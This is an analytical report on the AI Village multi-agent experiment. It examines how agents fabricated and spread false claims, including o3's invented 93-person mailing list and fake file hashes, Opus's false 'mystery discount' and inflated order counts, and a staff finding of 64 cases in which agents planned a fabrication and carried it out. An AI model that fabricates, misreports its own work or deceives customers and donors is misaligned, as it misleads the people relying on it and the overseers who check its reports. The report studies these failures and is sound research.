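GPT-4.1's wrong reports about its teammates caused a different kind of loss, since they could waste other agents' time as well as its own. An agent that hears a teammate is opening a Twitter account, for example, has a good reason not to open one itself. When staff put GPT-4.1 to sleep, they evidently thought the other three agents would do better without it. But in the next project GPT-4.1 wrote all of *Resonance* in the chat, and Claude 3.7 turned it into slides. GPT-4.1 could do that job without knowing what the other agents were doing, and everyone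 could read the result.

### The list of 93 people

The agents' most wasteful shared mistake came in June 2025, when they needed guests for their event. o3 referred to a mailing list of 93 people, which it had made up. According to AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap*, o3 told Claude 3.7 to look up the list, and Claude 3.7 took this as an instruction to create a file called "RESONANCE-Mailing-List-Export-93". The file was empty, but its name could make it look like the remains of a real list, and all four agents spent four days trying to recover the contents. o3 also reported SHA-256 hashes, which are fingerprints calculated from a file's contents, for files that didn't exist.

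Several people repeatedly told the agents that the list had never existed, but the agents kept searching. Claude Opus 4 tried to rebuild it from the addresses in its mailbox, which produced a list of the agents and the staff help desk. Claude 3.7's version also included three venues, and o3 eventually added some San Francisco media outlets.

The search took more than eight hours of every agent's time, according to Tekofsky. The whole event project lasted 48 session hours, so the agents lost at least a sixth of it. In the recap the search comes after the move to Dolores Park, which would make it four of the last six weekdays before the event. (The AI-written summary dates it a week earlier.)

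Tekofsky attributes the spread to "sycophantic agreement", meaning the agents went along with o3 too readily. Each agent could then record the claim in its memory as a fact, as happened with o3's invented budget. An agent would also see three teammates searching, which looked like confirmation, and then record its own search.

Agreement among four agents is good evidence only if each has checked separately. If each agent would be wrong one time in five, and their errors are unrelated, four agents who all check will all be wrong only once in 625 times. If one checks and the other three repeat its answer, all four will be wrong one time in five. In the case of the contact list, none of the agents had checked.

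All four agents joined the search for the contact list. They came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and this mix might have been expected to help, since models from different companies may make different mistakes. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, treats fabrication as a weakness of single models and concentrates on failures that arise when agents interact. The contact list involved both kinds of failure, since o3 could have invented it while working alone, but the interaction between agents meant that it wasted the time of all four.

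Staff had more success when they caught a made-up claim early. In May a newly arrived agent, o4-mini, announced that the draft of *Resonance* was about 4,500 words long, though it had never opened it. Within minutes, Binksmith told it to stop making things up because it would confuse the other agents. By 13 June, a belief had spread among the agents that the sign-up form had received responses and lost them. Binksmith told them that one of them had probably hallucinated this and "then you all recorded it to your memory". Three days later Opus opened the actual form and found eight real sign-ups.

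Agents may reject a human correction when it conflicts with their shared history. Kozobarich describes an incident, possibly the same one, in which agents spent a day looking for a document that didn't exist and took the humans' denial as gaslighting. The agents treated the logs of their search, and of their discussions about whether the document was real, as evidence that it existed. She also cites an experiment on the "Mandela effect", in which many people share a false memory. AI agents in the experiment heard persuasive but false evidence from other agents in a group discussion, and later adopted the false claims as memories. The experiment suggests that what happened with the contact list may not be specific to o3 and its teammates.

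### Rivals who shared their fixes

The merchandise competition gave the agents a reason to doubt one another, since only one of them could win, but they were slow to act on it. In the first week they wrote troubleshooting guides and set up shared Drive folders, much as they had for charity. On 3 July, day 93, they got a clear message that they were competing as individuals. They then promoted their own shops but kept giving one another technical fixes, according to AI Digest's AI-written summary. *AI Village reacts to HuggingFace incident*, a 2026 staff post that compares the Village with a group of OpenAI agents that had attacked the company Hugging Face, confirms that agents from every model family helped their rivals.

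The agents' habit of helping each other is not surprising, because their makers train them to be helpful and three of the four had already spent months on shared goals. But it is hard to find a sale that resulted from this help. A viewer got Opus's shop open and a member of staff found out why Gemini couldn't list its shirt, while none of the accounts describes comparable help from a rival. Advice from a rival could also do harm. Gemini complained about broken interfaces when the problem was mostly its own misclicks, and this led other agents to doubt their own computers.

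Rivalry led to one useful check, when o3 debunked Opus's "mystery discount". The AI-written summary dates this to day 109, four days after the contest ended, but Gemini 2.5 Pro's article links to day 104, the day before the deadline, which is the more plausible date.

o3 was an unlikely fact-checker, having invented the contact list a few weeks earlier. But it had something to gain from proving Opus wrong, and it looked at the shop's checkout, which Opus's announcements couldn't change. Nobody had taken a comparable step with the contact list, such as asking o3 for a single name on it. The check had little effect all the same. Opus claimed that the exposé only added to the mystique, and by then there was hardly any time left for it to lose customers.

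### One agent or several

Staff have tried giving some of the Village's goals to one agent alone. Tekofsky reports in her review of 2025 that such agents were typically "similarly effective to the whole village". This is the most direct evidence on whether the team was worth having, but she mentions only "a few experiments" and doesn't name the goals or models, give scores, or say whether money was involved. Her remark therefore doesn't show that a lone agent would have raised $1,984.

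It fits what happened in the first drive, where Claude 3.7 did most of the useful work. It also matters for the cost, because the models and servers for four agents cost roughly $4,600 over the drive, and one agent might have cost about a quarter of that, or $1,150. On this rough estimate, Claude 3.7 would have covered its own costs by raising 58% of the team's total. But one agent might have drawn fewer donors. Most donors were people who watched the Village, and four agents talking to one another are probably more fun to watch than one agent clicking through Gmail.

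It is also hard to tell whether competition between the shops increased their total sales. Opus's three rivals took 20 of the 44 orders, apparently from the same pool of viewers. Some of those customers might have bought from Opus if it had been the only seller. Others may have bought to support a favourite, in which case the contest brought in sales.

Sharing information clearly helped with one goal unrelated to money. In summer 2025 the agents competed to play the most games in a week. They announced in the chat which games they were beating, and others copied those choices and ended up with higher totals than they would have reached alone, Tekofsky writes. When staff repeated the goal without letting agents share information in the chat, the agents stuck with the first game they picked. She doesn't say how many times staff repeated it, but they did deliberately change one thing for the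 comparison.

An agent that copies a tip about a game soon sees whether its score goes up, but a tip about fundraising is much harder to test when 26 people donate in 38 days. The store owners may also have copied one another. o3 and Gemini published on Telegraph, as Opus did. Publishing there was easy, but there was little sign that it sold merchandise to anyone outside the Village.

### Coordination in 2026

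By 2026 staff had taken some precautions against bad teammates. They had removed o3, which had invented information for months, and the separate chat room left the strongest models what Binksmith calls "undistracted by their less capable predecessors". The four agents who began the second charity drive also had far less trouble making and sharing things than the first team had.

The agents still distracted one another from reaching donors. Kozobarich reports that the fundraisers worried that people wouldn't trust a campaign run by AIs, and adopted the motto "Verify the rails, not the custodians", meaning that donors should rely on official links and public receipts rather than the agents' good character. This was sound advice, but the agents put more effort into building and promoting their checks than into reaching people who might give. According to Tekofsky, Kimi K2.6 possibly picked up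 "every bad habit in the group". Another false belief the team shared was that the 2025 total was $232.

The agents' behaviour in other 2026 goals was mixed. According to staff in the Hugging Face post, agents have interfered with one another's code in every goal so far. They sometimes agree to collaborate and sometimes commit to competing, and staff don't yet know why. Some agents showed signs of more independent judgment. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to go along when DeepSeek-V3.2 tried to get Gemini to accept a made-up performance metric, and during a summer goal about maximising scores, some agents corrected others who were considering adjusting the scoring. But when GPT-5.5 wrote an inadequate specification for a leader that the agents were supposed to train, Claude Opus 4.7 agreed at once and expanded it, seemingly because its memory had primed it to seek consensus.

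Newer agents could still convince each other of something false, as they did over a Manifold loan. On 6 August 2026, Claude Opus 4.5 passed on to a user, aydi, a request that Opus 4.6 send all its play money to the lender. It told two other users, but not aydi, that Opus 4.6 had refused. The next morning it reread its conversation with aydi, didn't remember writing the messages, and wondered whether someone had hacked it. GLM-5.2 had been keeping a numbered list of supposed manipulation attempts and accepted the alleged impersonation as another example. Three of the agents then included the story in a draft article. floomf2653 compared the story with the recordings and found that nobody had impersonated Opus 4.5.

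Newer models may make fewer things up, as Tekofsky found with GPT-5.2, which would leave a group with fewer false claims to spread. Results would then improve even if the agents were no better at checking what their teammates tell them. Distinguishing the effect of fewer fabrications from that of better checking would take a systematic count. Binksmith has invited researchers to use the transcripts to study how cooperativeness changes over time, but no such study seems to have appeared yet, and floomf2653's reconstruction covers only one episode. The AI Digest dataset includes the stated goal of each computer session, so a researcher could start by counting how many sessions the two fundraising teams spent on documents for one another and how many on reaching donors.

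## What the agents reported about money, checked against the accounts

Only one of the four agents in the merchandise competition, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, knew how many orders it had. The other three learned they were wrong when Binksmith posted the results from their Printful accounts on AI Digest's timeline on 16 July 2025.

| Agent | Orders it thought it had | Orders in its Printful account |
|---|---|---|
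| Claude Opus 4 | About 40 | 24 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 8 | 8 |
| o3 | 0 | 8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 4 |

The agents' counts add up to about 48, close to the true total of 44, because the nonexistent orders Opus counted happened to make up for the real ones o3 and Gemini missed.

### Three wrong order counts

Binksmith thought o3 and Gemini probably hadn't looked at their orders pages lately. This helps explain why o3 tried to buy something from its own shop on the last day. One order could not have won the contest, but if o3 believed it had no sales, it might have wanted to avoid finishing with zero.

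After the results came out, o3 spent hours looking for a button to export its order data from Printful, while someone in the chat kept insisting that the button was right there. According to the AI-written summary, o3 decided that its type of shop had no analytics, and the next day it started writing a program to log where visitors came from before they reached the shop. It could have learned about its eight sales during the contest by opening the orders page.

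Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote that it had thought its store was "a ghost town". In its article, Gemini remembered choosing Redbubble to sell its bear shirt, but the editor points out that the shirt was on Printful and that the Redbubble shop apparently never worked. This mix-up may be one reason Gemini never checked for orders. Gemini ended the article by considering donating its $22 profit to an open-source project for browser stability, so it evidently still blamed the browser.

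The AI-written summary's explanation doesn't fit Opus's count, which was far too high. According to the summary, Opus saw "(4) Orders" in the title of its browser tab and took this for its total, when the number covered only active orders. That mistake would have made the count too low. Opus may have added up the numbers it saw at different times, counting some orders more than once. Binksmith wrote only that he thought Opus was misreading the interface.

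Opus shared its numbers with customers. One article announced nine orders in one hour, which would be more than a third of all the orders Opus received during the contest. That is possible, but Opus's report is weak evidence for it because Opus overcounted its orders by two thirds.

### The $232 record

The 2026 fundraising team kept a much better count of its money. Gemini 3.1 Pro (bot) told readers of the EA Forum that the campaign page took its total directly from Every.org and DonorDrive through their APIs, which let a program request data instead of reading it off a screenshot. The agents also published the total in a file that other programs could read, to help show that the campaign was legitimate.

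None of this corrected the agents' belief that the previous year's total was $232, when it was $1,984. In a post on DEV, Gemini 3.1 Pro mentioned the file and the public logs, then asked for a sixth donor to help beat "last year's record of $232".

gemini-3-1-pro later explained that the agents had seen the $232 figure on "one of the agents' pages". In a message to its teammates, it called this "Sonnet's page", but it's unclear which page it meant. By the end of the 2025 drive the two JustGiving pages had raised $1,481 and $503, so $232 can't have been the final total on either. It could be an early total that somebody copied down during the first week, when the drive had raised about $300. The agents could have found the right figure by searching the Village's history or looking up AI Digest's recap of the drive, which has "$2,000" in its title.

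The mistake may have affected what people gave. When the team had $205, it needed another $27 to equal the supposed record, and the sixth donor gave $30. This could be a coincidence, but it seems the donor wanted the agents to win. On 10 April, *FINAL COUNTDOWN* (gemini-3-1-pro, 2026) announced that the team had beaten the record and set a new target of $250. The team was still about $1,750 short of the real record. If donors had known this, they might have given more or decided that the target was hopeless.

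The agents reacted well when Binksmith corrected them on 14 April. Gemini rewrote one of its posts to begin with the correction, gave the 2025 total for each charity and admitted to "a major misconception". But it did not add a correction to gemini-3-1-pro's earlier post, whose title still includes "$232 Benchmark Crushed".

The agents were also careless about who was raising the money. Besides the posts that put the team at 12, Claude Sonnet 4.6's first appeal on the EA Forum listed DeepSeek among the AIs collaborating on the fundraiser, but DeepSeek-V3.2 was in the other chat room with the role-players. Readers would have thought the team was larger and more varied than it was, though this didn't affect where their donations went.

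### What the agents told customers and donors

The most blatant false claim to customers was Opus's 38.5% "mystery discount", which buyers supposedly got through a secret mechanism. o3 titled its rebuttal "No, Opus Doesn't Have a 38.5% Discount".

Nobody has explained where Opus got the figure of 38.5%, but it may have come from its wrong order count. If Opus divided the money from 24 orders by the 40 orders it thought it had, customers would have seemed to be paying 40% less than they really were. A slightly different count on the day could explain the difference between 40% and 38.5%. Opus would then have noticed a discount it didn't remember setting up, which would explain why it called the discount a mystery. This is a guess, but the transcripts could confirm it or rule it out.

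Even if the guess is right, Opus advertised the discount without trying its own checkout. After o3's article, Opus had specific evidence that the discount didn't exist, but it treated the article as part of the mystique. An honest misunderstanding could excuse the first announcement but not that response. The harm to customers was probably small, since anyone who came for the discount would have seen the full price before paying.

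Sonnet counted its orders correctly, but its reports about its marketing were unreliable. Tekofsky writes that Sonnet claimed to have sent outreach emails and to have Instagram and Google landing pages for its shop, until a fan emailed to point out that none of this had happened. According to the AI-written account on AI Digest's page about the contest, however, Sonnet did email influencers, but the emails bounced. The two accounts may describe different emails, or Tekofsky may mean that no outreach reached anyone. Sonnet's reports are also the most likely source of the "marketing collaborations" that Gemini credited to Sonnet.

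Sonnet made a similar mistake during the 2025 charity drive when it sent a thank-you email to an invented address. The idea was sensible because, as Tekofsky notes, thanking donors makes them more likely to give again. No donor received the email, so the mistake misled only Sonnet.

The thank-you page that Minuteandone objected to in the 2026 drive could have misled real donors. A generated letter like this can mislead even without false statements about money, because people value a thank-you note on the assumption that someone wrote it for them. The donors to this campaign were mostly fans of the agents, so they would have cared more than most. The AI-written summary on AI Digest's page gives no details of what the agents changed in response.

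### Error, invention and intent

Whether Opus believed in its discount makes little difference to a customer. *New sources of inaccuracy?*, a commentary in Harvard's *Misinformation Review*, defines misinformation as any content that contradicts the best available evidence, which would cover the discount whatever Opus believed. The cause of a false report matters more to someone deciding whether to trust an agent with a shop, because reading the screen more accurately would prevent a misread browser tab but wouldn't stop an agent from knowingly reporting something false.

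Opus's order count and the $232 record were errors in which the agents misunderstood real numbers on real pages, but o3 had no source at all for the mailing list of 93 people. Tekofsky thinks such inventions can begin innocently. In one case o3, starting with an empty memory, got stuck while opening a Twitter account and made up a placeholder name and password. If it later shortened its notes and cut the word "placeholder", the invented details would look real. Staff compared how often the models invented data and then forgot they had done so, and found that o3 did it a lot and none of the others had the habit. Tekofsky doesn't give the counts.

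Calling a false statement a lie requires evidence that the agent knew it was false. As of November 2025, staff had not found a case in which an agent stated an intent to lie in its chain of thought and then lied. Tekofsky had looked at the agents' emails, their memories and the reasoning behind their messages, and found plenty of convenient falsehoods. When Sonnet made up user numbers for the agents' puzzle game, its reasoning was just "User growth/traction metrics to demonstrate relevance". This shows why Sonnet included the numbers, but not whether it knew they were false. It might have been lying, or filling in a part of a promotional email where numbers usually go.

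According to Tekofsky's February 2026 review of the year, staff then ran a wider search of 109,000 summaries of the agents' chains of thought and found 64 cases in which an agent expressed an intent to fabricate information and then did so. The agents reported fake web addresses, for example, or actions they had never taken. That is about one case in every 1,700 summaries, and it overturns the November finding.

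The share of dishonest statements among the agents' reports could be much higher than this figure, because many of the summaries presumably cover routine steps, such as clicking through a form, where the agent has nothing to lie about. Staff would also have missed any agent that deceived people without first writing down a plan, and any plan that a summary left out. They could also have counted some harmless plans as deceptive, since a summary could make "use placeholder data for now" sound like a decision to deceive.

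Tekofsky doesn't explain how staff searched the summaries, what they counted as intent, which models were responsible, or whether anyone checked the 64 cases against the full text. The November article, *What Do We Tell the Humans?*, doesn't provide these details because it appeared more than two months earlier and describes a less systematic reading. It's also unknown whether any of the 64 cases involved money.

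The finding shows that some of the agents' false reports were deliberate in the plainest sense, but it does not show that the rest were innocent. Tekofsky stresses that agents also told self-serving falsehoods with no sign of intent in their reasoning, and the known false claims about donations and sales could all be of that kind.

### Newer models

According to Tekofsky's review, the early agents often fabricated information, but by late 2025 the agents tended "to be more truthful". She gives no rate for either period. Her November article suggests the improvement was uneven, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, both new that autumn, wrote some of the most exaggerated emails about the benefits tool.

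Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model from the spring, did best in that article. It sent seven accurate emails, and Tekofsky named it "Most Honest Village Agent So Far". The same agent had missed all four of its sales and blamed its own misclicks on software that was working. It seems to have been sincere but badly mistaken, so its honesty would have done little to help anyone relying on its sales reports.

Seven emails are also too few to show much. Tekofsky writes that when the agents promoted their puzzle game, most of them were accurate at first but became less so after about five to ten emails. Gemini may have stopped before it reached that point.

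The agents of 2026 reported their own donations reliably, probably in large part because of the APIs. They also admitted mistakes more readily. Gemini publicly corrected the $232 figure, and Claude Opus 4.7 retracted its own claims so often that "Third retraction in four days. Same failure mode" became a recurring headline on ClawPrint. These corrections were a better response than Opus 4 gave to o3's article, but Opus 4.7 kept making the same kind of claim it had retracted.

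### Errors in the published record

Some of the agents' mistakes appear in AI Digest's history of the Village. In the AI-written summary of the merchandise competition, Opus finishes with 40 orders, o3 has no sales and Gemini never lists a product. These look like the agents' false beliefs, copied from the chat. The correct numbers are in Binksmith's message, on the next page of the same timeline.

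o3's article about the discount probably dates from day 104, the date in Gemini's link, rather than day 109, the date in the summary. Day 104 was a Monday, while day 109 was a Saturday, when the Village is normally off.

Staff figures can be wrong too. Tekofsky puts merchandise sales at $200, but a few paragraphs later she gives profits of $126 for Opus and about $40 for each of its three competitors, or roughly $246 in total. Sales can't be lower than the profit made on them, so the $200 figure must be wrong, even without checking it against Binksmith's figures. She might have taken it from Sonnet's revenue of $198 or the two Claude shops' combined profit of $194, but the review gives no source.

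Other conflicting reports can't be checked against the accounts. According to the AI-written summary in AI Digest's *Reduce global poverty as much as you can* (2025), the agents emailed more than 50 charities and received "zero responses", but Tekofsky reports two replies from Heifer International, both rejections. Her version is more reliable because she examined the emails. The summary could still be right about the period it covers, 20 to 31 October, if Heifer replied later. The dates on the emails would show whether it did.

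Checking a summary's dates against each other also helps. According to the summary of the 2026 charity drive, the agents had believed in the $232 record "for weeks" when Binksmith corrected them, but the drive was only 12 days old at the time.

For anything more complicated, readers have to go back to the recordings. Most entries in the summaries give a day and a time, and readers can replay the Village from that moment, as floomf2653 did with the Manifold loan. AI Digest now offers grants of $1,000 to $6,000 for studying the Village's data. A recipient could find where Opus first mentioned 38.5% and see which numbers it had just viewed.
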